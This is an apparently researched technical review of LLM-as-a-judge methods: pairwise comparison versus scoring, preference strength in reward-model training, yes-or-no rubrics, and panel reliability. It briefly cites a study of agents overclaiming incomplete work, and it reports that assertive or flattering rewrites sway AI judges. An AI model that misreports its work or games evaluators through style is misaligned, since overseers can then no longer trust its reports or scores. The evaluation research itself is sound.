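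An operator can restore the missing information about absolute quality by adding an output of known quality. If the evaluator compares every output with a barely acceptable example, each comparison becomes an accept-or-reject verdict.

One comparison also doesn't show the size of the gap because, as Sood points out, the sign of a difference is the same for a narrow win and a large one. Repeating the comparison helps if the evaluator makes enough errors, because a narrow winner will lose more often than a clear one. But if a 9 beats both a 4 and a 2 every time, the results don't show which gap is wider.

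### How many comparisons a ranking needs

In the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical information that one comparison gives about the gap between two outputs is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the better one wins. This is largest for evenly matched pairs:

| Better output wins | *p*(1 − *p*) | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
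| 75% | 0.19 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2,525 |

When one answer is much better than the other, comparing them gives little information about the size of the gap, because the better answer almost always wins. An analyst can estimate the gap only from the rare upsets, and it takes many comparisons to collect enough of them.

Ranking 100 outputs by comparing every pair once takes 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950 comparisons. If the evaluator never made a mistake, far fewer well-chosen comparisons would be enough. There are 100! possible orders and each comparison gives at most one bit, so the minimum is log₂(100!), or about 525. Scoring each output once takes 100 calls.

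Evaluators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, and those pairs determine which of two neighbours ranks higher. If the better output wins 75 per cent of comparisons, the majority verdict from nine comparisons will be right about 95 per cent of the time. If it wins only 60 per cent, reaching the same accuracy takes about 65 comparisons. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. If a judge consistently prefers the worse output, repeating the comparison makes the wrong result look more certain.

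### Evidence that judges agree more on comparisons

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how reliably one judge can tell AI systems apart. Some of the error in a system's average comes from the choice of prompts, and it shrinks as the judge sees more of them. The rest comes from the judge's taste for particular systems, perhaps because it likes their style, and no number of prompts removes it. One judge's reliability therefore has a ceiling:

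ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from the judge's tastes)

When nine judges scored answers from 0 to 5, the ceiling was between .60 and .79 on four sets of prompts. Four judges also compared answers from each of 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same 24 prompts. They made each comparison twice in both orders, and the ceiling rose to .986.

These figures probably overstate the improvement. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an old one and a duplicate. With only the six current judges, the ceiling for scores was between .80 and .93. The comparisons produced complete data for only 11 systems, and without the models from 2023 the ceiling for comparisons was .954 to .974. A judge's overall strictness can't explain the remaining advantage, because it moves every system's score equally and Anand's measure excludes it. The judges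 seem to have agreed more about which answer was better than about how good each one was.

Comparing two answers cancels out a judge's strictness but not its position bias. Systems in Anand's experiment won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. The median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons was 7.0 points, so a researcher who always put the new system first could get an improvement of that size from the order alone. Position bias also distorted the tournaments run by Gondara and colleagues. Averaging over both orders removes most of it.

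Even with both orders, one judge could reliably detect a difference in win rate (the share of comparisons a system wins) only if it was at least 19.1 points with 30 prompts, or 10.1 points with 500. Anand's variances imply that an unlimited number of prompts would lower this minimum only to about 9 points. Adding a second judge would lower it to 7.5 points with 500 prompts. Thirty-seven of the 53 published improvements were too small to detect by the single-judge standard, although the published work used other judges and prompts.

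### Irrelevant style changes more comparisons than scores

Judges can agree with each other because they share a bias. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant style affects comparisons more than scores. The judges were four open models, two small and two large, from the Llama and Qwen families.

The experiment first recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs taken from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any mistakes. The judges' preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 per cent of cases when they compared the pair again, and in about 9 per cent when they instead scored each answer from 1 to 7. Across the four judges and three styles, the rate ranged from 25.5 to 42.5 per cent with comparisons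 and from 7 to 12 per cent with scores.

MT-Bench has no right answers, and a rewritten answer might be clearer, so Tripathi and colleagues also used prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They paired answers that followed all the rules and differed only in style, and told the judges to consider only the rules, so the correct result was always a tie. The judges gave equal scores to 85 to 93 per cent of these pairs, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties.

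Equal scores would be less impressive if the judges gave almost every answer a 7. To check for this, the researchers changed one answer so that it broke one, two or three of the rules and sounded more assertive. The scores still identified the answer that followed the rules about as often as before. The comparisons did much worse, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules. On this criterion, scoring reduced the influence of style while still allowing the judges to detect faults.

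The bias can also change a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a more assertive style. Those models climbed considerably when judges compared answers, but the ranking moved less when judges scored them. The judges in these experiments are now old, and the researchers left out GPT models partly because of their strong position bias. The 35 per cent figure may not hold for current judges, so the test is worth repeating on them.

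### Clear winners with nearly equal scores

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged two good answers to each of 29 tasks. They compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet on average, 86.4 per cent of the comparisons for a task agreed with the majority choice. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates very small differences.

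The results allow another explanation. The scores for one answer varied by about 0.6 points from run to run. If the comparisons used equally noisy evidence, Thurstone's formula predicts that 34 to 41 per cent of them would go against the majority, but only 13.6 per cent did. The judges were therefore responding to something consistent that hardly showed in the scores. It might have been a real difference, since both answers averaged above 9 and left little room on the scale to show one, or it might have been irrelevant style or the answer's position. Repeating the comparisons can't distinguish these possibilities, and the study had no correct answers to check against.

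Tasks also varied widely around the average. On about half of them the choice was almost always the same, while on 28 per cent of tasks more than a fifth of the comparisons went against the majority. Matching the majority of all 50 comparisons 95 per cent of the time took three runs on the stable tasks and 11 on average, but even 50 were not enough on the unstable ones. Turning off random sampling reduced disagreement with the majority to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges came from one company, and the pairs of answers were deliberately close.

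Sood argues that a judge can be bad at scoring answers but still good at telling which of two is better. In a public dataset of 480 answers, GPT-4.1-nano's scores had a correlation of only .39 with GPT-5's. But when GPT-4.1-nano gave two answers different scores, it put them in the same order as GPT-5 74 per cent of the time. The contrast between these figures is weaker than it looks, because both come from the same scores and the 74 per cent leaves out ties. With ties counted as half right, the agreement was 64 per cent. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of .39 would produce about 63 per cent. Turning scores into an order therefore added no information here. Asking the judge to compare the answers directly might have added some, but this analysis didn't test that.

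If a judge's scores and comparisons disagree, a developer can also train it to be consistent. *FairJudge* (2026) describes training that rewards a judge when the two match for the same answers. Consistent results would be easier to use, but both the scores and the comparisons could still rank the wrong answer higher.

### Hard and soft comparisons

A judge can compare answers A and B by choosing one or by giving the probability that A is better. "Hard" Bradley–Terry uses only the choices. The soft version uses the probabilities, so a .55 counts as .55 of a win for A and .45 of a win for B. If the probabilities fit the model perfectly, both versions give the same ranking, because the higher-scoring answer in each pair always has a probability above one half.

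Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, compared the two versions using eight small open models as judges. The judges compared every pair of 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles, in both orders, on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. That takes 240 comparisons per article and criterion, where scoring would take 16 calls. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores for some of the judges and for the panel of all eight:

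| Judge | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .446 | .424 |
| DeepSeek 7B | .361 | .332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .500 | .504 |
| All eight together | .473 | .494 |

Discarding the probabilities improved the ranking for six of the eight individual judges, though only slightly in two cases. Qian and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent probabilities. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The soft version has to fit the sizes of the conflicting probabilities, while the hard version fits only their directions. Across a panel, the judges' inconsistencies partly average out and the probabilities become useful again. The soft version was better for the panel on all four criteria for summaries, and on three of four in a second test with chatbot replies.

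The exception was judging how engaging a reply was, where the judges averaged .44 cycles per set of three replies, compared with .25 for coin tosses. Position bias probably contributed, since a judge that always chose the first answer would seem to prefer A to B or B to A depending on which came first.

Qian and colleagues then gave each judge *k* its own factor σₖ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)/σₖ))

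A large σₖ means that the judge's probabilities are a poor guide to the gap, so the model gives them less weight. The program estimates these factors along with the scores, without human labels. This weighting raised the panel's correlation on the summaries from .494 to .505, about the same as Gemma's alone. An operator without human labels wouldn't have known to pick Gemma, so the panel is still useful. On the chatbot replies, knowing which judges to trust mattered more than having their probabilities. Weighting the judges gave an average correlation of .598 with probabilities and .602 with choices alone.

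### When votes and average benefit disagree

Developers also use comparisons to train models. In the usual method, people or AI judges choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a number *r*. Training minimises

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability with *r* in place of *s*. The language model then learns to write answers with high rewards. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In both cases training needs to know how much better one answer is than another, because improving some answers can make others worse, but the data contain only choices.

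Suppose 60 per cent of users are better off by 1 unit with answer A than with answer B, and the other 40 per cent are better off by 5 units with B. If everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 to 40 and the reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above B. But averaged over all users, the gain is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from A and 0.4 × 5 = 2 from B, so training on votes favours the answer with less than a third of the average benefit. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of the 60 per cent more precise.

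The same conflict can arise between prompts even when there is only one user. A new model might phrase 60 per cent of its answers slightly better than the old one does and make serious errors in the other 40 per cent. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the best model from ordinal data, which record only which of two answers to a prompt is better.

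The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt, and another about the second. They agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce identical data. Any training method must therefore select the same model for both developers, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

The proof doesn't rule out every kind of comparison. Asking the developers which whole model they prefer would tell them apart, because they would have to weigh one prompt against the other, but that question would take much more work to answer. The proof also doesn't show how often the conflict arises in practice.

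The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a preference from how often people choose each answer, but people can choose a slightly better answer as often as a much better one. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would assign both pairs about the same gap. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair, which isn't enough to show how often people prefer each answer.

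### Paying for the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting cardinal data, which record how much better an answer is. They asked five people how much they would pay, from a fixed imaginary budget, to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. If *w* is the stated payment, training then minimises

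(*r*(better answer) − *r*(worse answer) − *w*)²

In one experiment, labellers judged two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and a payment for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO, which uses only the choices, did so in 83 per cent. The choices were usually enough, since the two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those cases, where the size of a preference changed the result, training on the payments favoured the preferred model 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent.

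In another experiment, an existing reward model supplied the preferences, and training on exact differences in reward produced a 50 per cent larger gain in average reward than training on choices. This shows how much training could benefit if people reported the strength of their preferences perfectly.

Results with real payments were more modest. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on new pairs:

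| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments made the model give more weight to substance and less to style, as it should. The paper describes the last row as almost 55 per cent more wins, but that is only about ten more wins on a benchmark of 500 prompts, which could be due to chance.

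### Other ways to use the strength of a preference

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), an early study of machine translation, also favoured ratings. Sixteen people rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 people compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement between raters was about equally low for both formats, at .23 and .24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reward models trained on the ratings predicted translation quality better than those trained on the comparisons, with a correlation of .22 against .13. Using the reward models to train a translation system raised its score on a standard measure from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. However, the ratings provided more data, since the same translations gave 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons.

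*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains how levels such as "slightly better" can help. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A. A binary label is then 1 with probability .8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is .16. Now suppose raters can also report a tie, worth .5, and they do so 40 per cent of the time and choose A the other 60 per cent. The average label is still .8, but its variance is only .06, so the reward model has less random variation to fit. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels have this advantage whenever their average matches the share of people who prefer A.

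They tested the theory by generating labels from a larger reward model and training two small ones. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, which differed from the training data:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

A third level gave two-thirds to three-quarters of the improvement that exact probabilities gave. But the format made almost no difference on new pairs from the training collection. The generated labels were also constructed to satisfy the theory's condition, which people's labels might not satisfy.

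"Slightly better" means something different in this theory than in Whitfill and Slocum's work. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that it means 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer. By that definition, removing a spelling mistake counts as making an answer much better, because nearly everyone would prefer it, even though the benefit is tiny. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, ideal labels of this kind would average exactly .6 and still favour A. A developer who wants to maximise average benefit therefore has to ask raters how large the benefit is.

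Developers have often handled strength ratings by rule of thumb. Liu and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers collected four levels of preference, then merged the two strongest and discarded the others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three other methods that rely on numbers the developer has to choose. One requires a larger gap in reward for stronger preferences, one gives strong preferences up to three times the weight of weak ones, and one converts the levels into probabilities such as .95 and .65.

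Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the cut points that best fit the raters' answers, as the graded response model does for ratings. These cut points divide the difference in reward into bands, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The method matched or beat the earlier ones on tests of chat, reasoning and safety. On new pairs, it predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85 per cent of the time. It still doesn't show whether raters used "significantly better" to mean a larger benefit or greater confidence.

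### Strength ratings differ between people

The case against collecting strengths is that people use them differently. One rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Comparisons avoid this because everyone's choice counts equally. Analysts can standardise strengths by dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did. Kreutzer and colleagues also subtracted each person's average, which raised agreement between raters from .23 to .28.

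Standardising can also remove real differences. Suppose the 40 per cent who gain 5 from answer B really gain five times as much as everyone else on every question. Dividing by each person's standard deviation turns their 5 into a 1, so A wins, as it did in the vote. Without standardising, people who exaggerate or can afford to name larger sums have more influence. Whitfill and Slocum's proof avoids the problem by treating the preferences as those of one developer, but the problem remains when a dataset comes from many people.

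Random noise is easier to deal with. In the 60 and 40 per cent example, suppose 100 people report their gains and each report contains an error with a standard deviation of 5, as large as the biggest gain. Their average would still favour B about 99 per cent of the time, while a majority of their votes would nearly always favour A. The noise matters more when there are few reports. *ResponseRank* (2025) estimates the strength of a preference from how long people take to choose. It recovered the sizes of preferences better than Bradley–Terry did, but its advantage shrank as the response times became noisier.

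A developer can ask for both a choice and the strength of the preference. If the strengths are too noisy or too hard to compare between people, the developer can still use the choices. The extra question adds little time to each judgment.

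## Adding up many yes-or-no answers

A developer can ask more yes-or-no questions instead of asking how much better one answer is than another. Ten yes-or-no answers about one output add up to a score from 0 to 10, which has about as many levels as AI judges effectively use on a 0 to 100 scale.

Yes-or-no questions are also easier to define and to audit. Someone who writes a 1 to 5 scale has to explain what separates a 3 from a 4, then check that evaluators understand it the same way. The question "Does the function return the right median for lists of even length?" has only one boundary, and anyone who doubts the verdict can run the function. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by Peng, Qi and colleagues, uses yes-or-no criteria for similar reasons. They tested how well judges check single criteria against research reports and records of coding agents.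 Two groups of people independently labelled the 2,458 cases and agreed on 90.4 per cent of them, with a kappa of .81. The approach also works on a large scale. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria.

### Whether the yes-or-no format itself improves agreement

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared AI judges' verdicts with people's on a benchmark of research reports. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (accuracy averaged over the possible answers), was .72 to .76 with yes-or-no criteria and .53 to .57 when evaluators could also give partial credit. Part of this gap arises because three options leave more ways to disagree than two.

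*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source tool for scoring outputs with rubrics, reports mixed results. Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 artificial chatbot conversations on criteria that included one yes-or-no criterion and four graded ones. It matched the reference label 87 per cent of the time on the yes-or-no criterion, but only 38 to 58 per cent of the time on the graded ones. However, its graded answers were within one level of the reference 85 to 93 per cent of the time. A graded criterion also had the highest kappa, .72, calculated with a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, compared with .64 for the yes-or-no criterion.

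Checklists help partly by specifying what the judge should look for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) replaced scores on a few abstract dimensions with a fixed checklist for each question, and the rank correlation between judges rose from .35 to .82. Its checklist items allow half credit, so the gain can't come from forcing yes-or-no answers. A good reference answer may make the checklist unnecessary. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six AI judges grade answers to 12 exam questions. Their intraclass correlation was .88 with the full rubric, .89 with only the official answer, and .63 with neither.

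A developer can collect many yes-or-no answers about an output by repeating one question, asking several judges, or asking about several criteria. Each method adds different information.

### Repeating one question

If a judge answers "yes" with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the share of "yes" answers in *n* runs estimates *p* with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

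For *p* = .7, the standard error is .14 after ten runs and .05 after 100. If the judge answers without reasoning first, *p* is the probability of its "yes" token, which an operator with access to token probabilities could read in a single call.

Repetition recovers graded information only if the judge is somewhat inconsistent. Suppose its evidence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The judge will accept an output that lies 0.5 above the cut-off in 69 per cent of runs, and one that lies 1.5 above it in 93 per cent, so the acceptance rates show which output is better. If the evidence never varied, the judge would accept both outputs every time, and further runs would add no information.

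Some current judges are close to that case. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how honestly agents had reported incomplete work. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1 per cent of the cases.

People often use only the majority verdict, which discards the count again, since six "yes" answers out of ten then look the same as ten out of ten. Whether a majority is more accurate than one verdict depends on how the judge's errors are spread over the outputs. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, starts from the probability *r* that one verdict on a particular output is right. A majority of three is then right with probability

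3*r*² − 2*r*³

Taking the majority of three votes raises a 70 per cent chance of being right about an output to 78 per cent, but lowers a 30 per cent chance to 22 per cent. Voting therefore makes a judge wrong more often on the outputs it usually gets wrong. Suppose a judge's overall accuracy is 70 per cent. If it has a 70 per cent chance of being right on every output, three votes raise its accuracy to 78 per cent. If it is always right on 70 per cent of outputs and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 70 per cent.

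Running the judge twice on a labelled sample can distinguish these cases. Liu proves that the two results guarantee a gain from three votes only if exactly one verdict is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. When every output has a 70 per cent chance of being judged correctly, exactly one verdict is right 42 per cent of the time and both are wrong 9 per cent of the time, so voting helps. In the other case, exactly one is never right and both are wrong 30 per cent of the time.

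The gains usually come early. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came within three to five votes, and Yagubyan's judges needed about three runs to match their 50-run majority verdict 90 per cent of the time.

### Asking several judges

A different judge might be right where the first is consistently wrong, but only if the two make different errors. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of *n* judges has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Independent judges would have σ²/*n*, so the panel is worth

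effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Judges | ρ = .1 | ρ = .3 | ρ = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of .3, no panel is worth more than about 3.3 independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items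 and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, Kohli identified the best judge using the same labels that scored the panel, and an operator without labels wouldn't know which judge to choose.

Using several prompts with one model adds less than using several models. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judges, some from the same model family. Their errors correlated at .53 within families and .34 between them, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes.

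More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of .21, which made the ten worth 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs in a sample from RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of .56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. The number of independent votes doesn't measure accuracy. The majority verdict of these three was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ten small judges, with ties counted as wrong.

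Wrong reference labels can also make judges' errors look shared, because every good judge appears to fail on the same items. Suppose 4 per cent of the labels are wrong and three judges have a measured accuracy of 92 per cent. Even if their real errors were independent, their measured errors would have a correlation of about .43. Hossain and colleagues showed that random label errors hardly affect the estimate for the ten small judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels make little difference.

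Peng and colleagues, who resolved disagreements between their two groups of labellers, found less overlap between judges' errors. For pairs of judges drawn from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, it averaged 16 per cent for research reports and 21 per cent for coding. If overlap means the errors both judges made as a share of the errors either made, the correlation is still roughly .2, so three judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

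Changing the type of judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with JEV, the judge that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the verdicts where JEV was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. Here too, doubtful human labels could explain some of the agreement.

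An analyst who treats the votes as independent will overstate the evidence. On one part of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers using ten judges and samples of 100 pairs. The difference was significant in 79 per cent of samples when the test counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in only 52 per cent when it counted each pair once. On the mathematics questions, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

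Judging more prompts doesn't remove a judge's own preferences, as Anand also found. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges on 23 pairs of AI systems for which human votes showed a clear winner. With 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reliably picked the human favourite in 22 pairs, while eight of the pairs needed at least 50 human votes. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reach the human result in eight pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed in 16. A majority vote of five judges failed in three, more than either of the two best judges alone.

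### Ten weak criteria can make a reliable total

Asking about several criteria collects new facts about the output. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 for how reliability grows as a test gets longer. Suppose each of *K* yes-or-no verdicts has a reliability of *r*. A share *r* of its variance then comes from a quality that all the criteria measure, and the rest is specific to that criterion. In the total, the shared parts add up in step and contribute *K*²*r* to the variance, while the specific parts partly cancel and contribute only *K*(1 − *r*). The share that reflects the common quality is therefore

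reliability of the total = *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

| Criteria | Reliability of the total if each has .3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | .30 |
| 5 | .68 |
| 10 | .81 |
| 20 | .90 |
| 40 | .94 |

The total of ten verdicts has a reliability of .81, even though each verdict is mostly noise. Correlation between the verdicts helps here because it comes from the quality the developer wants to measure, whereas in a panel it comes from shared mistakes and does harm.

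The criteria also need to differ in difficulty. For the median function, they might be whether the program runs, whether it is right for lists of odd length, whether it is right for all lengths and whether it also handles an empty list. The function passes two of the four. Four such checks work like the four cut points of a five-level rating, which can keep 92 per cent of the information in normally distributed evidence. Four error-free checks of equal difficulty would all give the same verdict, so their total would carry no more information than one of them.

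### A reliability of .52 for a judge that was nearly always right

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested how well summed verdicts recover a known total. Zhu wrote ten facts for each science question and built 210 short answers from random selections of them, so the right verdict on every fact was known in advance. False or irrelevant sentences replaced many of the missing facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then gave a yes or no on each fact. For the 180 answers with usable replies, its totals correlated at .92 with the true totals.

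The judge was wrong on 4.7 per cent of verdicts, nearly always because it accepted a missing fact. It accepted 10.4 per cent of the missing facts and rejected 0.1 per cent of those present, so its totals were 0.46 points too high on average. If an answer needed five facts to pass, the judge passed or failed it correctly 92.8 per cent of the time. The task was easier than most, because the facts that were present appeared word for word. Counting all the unusable replies as errors would raise the error rate to 18.3 per cent.

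Zhu then calculated KR-20, a common reliability statistic for yes-or-no tests that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It was .52 for both the judge's verdicts and the perfectly correct ones, so the low value doesn't show that the judge was poor. Zhu had chosen the facts in each answer at random, so the presence of one fact did little to predict the others. The average correlation between the correct verdicts was only .098, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to .52 for ten criteria. KR-20 estimates whether scoring the answers on ten other facts would rank them in the same order. It doesn't measure whether the judge checked these ten correctly.

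In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A judge's errors can even raise KR-20. Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent. If the errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged .47.

The same effect would occur if a judge's general impression of an output coloured every verdict, which psychologists call a halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in 12 AI judges that scored several traits of each essay. After allowing for real differences between essays, the scores for different traits had an average correlation of .26. If a halo raised the correlation between ten verdicts from .1 to .3, the formula would give a reliability of .81 when only .53 was justified.

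Two other statistics also gave low values even when every verdict was correct. A dependability index from educational testing ranged from .54 to .68, and an estimate of classification accuracy ranged from .75 to .85. Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on correct verdicts too, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects each criterion. Yes-or-no criteria are easy to audit this way. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a developer would know which ones to rewrite.

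### Criteria that nearly every output passes

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all criteria alike. The two-parameter item response model gives each its own difficulty *b* and its own *a*, which describes how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. An output of quality *q* passes with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*q* − *b*)))

This is the graded response model with only one threshold. The information that a verdict gives about *q* is the squared slope of P divided by the variance of the verdict. The slope is *a*P(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so

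information = *a*²P(1 − P)

For a given *a*, a criterion that an output has a 50 per cent chance of passing gives 13 times as much information about its quality as one with a 98 per cent chance. A rubric with 50 criteria can therefore measure quality poorly if nearly every output passes 45 of them. Such criteria may still be necessary when the rubric is used as a gate. For example, a check for leaked passwords has to stop any agent that fails it, even if almost every agent passes.

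*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses the item response model to train language models. A small network reads each criterion and predicts its *a* and *b*. The program then finds the quality that best fits all the verdicts on an answer and uses it as the reward. Two answers that each meet five of ten criteria can receive different rewards if they meet different ones. The method uses the bell curve instead of the logistic formula above, which would rank answers only by the sum of *a* over the criteria they met.

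Depending on the model and dataset, between 52 and 80 per cent of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, so they could not separate the answers. Qwen3.5-4B met an average of 75.1 per cent of criteria when trained with the new reward, compared with 73.4 per cent when trained with ordinary weighted totals. For two other models, the difference was 0.2 percentage points or less. Each result comes from a single training run.

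The model can also save calls by judging the most informative criteria first. When Yazdani and colleagues judged only the most informative half of the criteria, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of ordinary training with every criterion and about 1 point below the new method with every criterion. With ordinary training, judging a random half instead of every criterion lowered the score by 2.3 points.

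All this assumes that the criteria measure one quality. The fitted quality explained 73 to 85 per cent of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Criteria with similar wording remained more dependent on each other than expected, so a rubric with two criteria for the same thing counts that thing twice.

### Totals can agree when single verdicts don't

Autorubric asks about each criterion in a separate call, to limit halos, and adds up the weighted verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch used it to compare three research systems on 65 questions with 931 yes-or-no criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5 per cent of single verdicts, with a kappa of only .53, but their totals put the three systems in the same order:

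| System | Criteria met, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Criteria met, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69% | 81% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62% | 77% |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 58% | 62% |

The percentages are weighted by the importance of each criterion. Adding up the verdicts averaged out much of the disagreement but left the difference in strictness between the judges. A system required to meet 70 per cent of the criteria would fail with one judge and could pass with the other. The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant only with Claude's verdicts.

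In Autorubric's tests on the chatbot conversations, larger panels helped little. Repeating Gemini's judgments three or five times raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, and doing the same with GPT-5.4-nano lowered its accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A panel of both models and Llama 3.1 8B was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Gemini alone.

Separate verdicts also show what needs fixing, which a total or a single rating does not. Rao and Callison-Burch had Llama 3.1 8B review ten scientific papers with a one-line instruction, and its reviews scored .47 on ten criteria. Another model then read which criteria the reviews had failed and why, and rewrote the instruction. The score rose to .85. With a different judge, it rose less, from .58 to .74.

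### Missing criteria and lost severity

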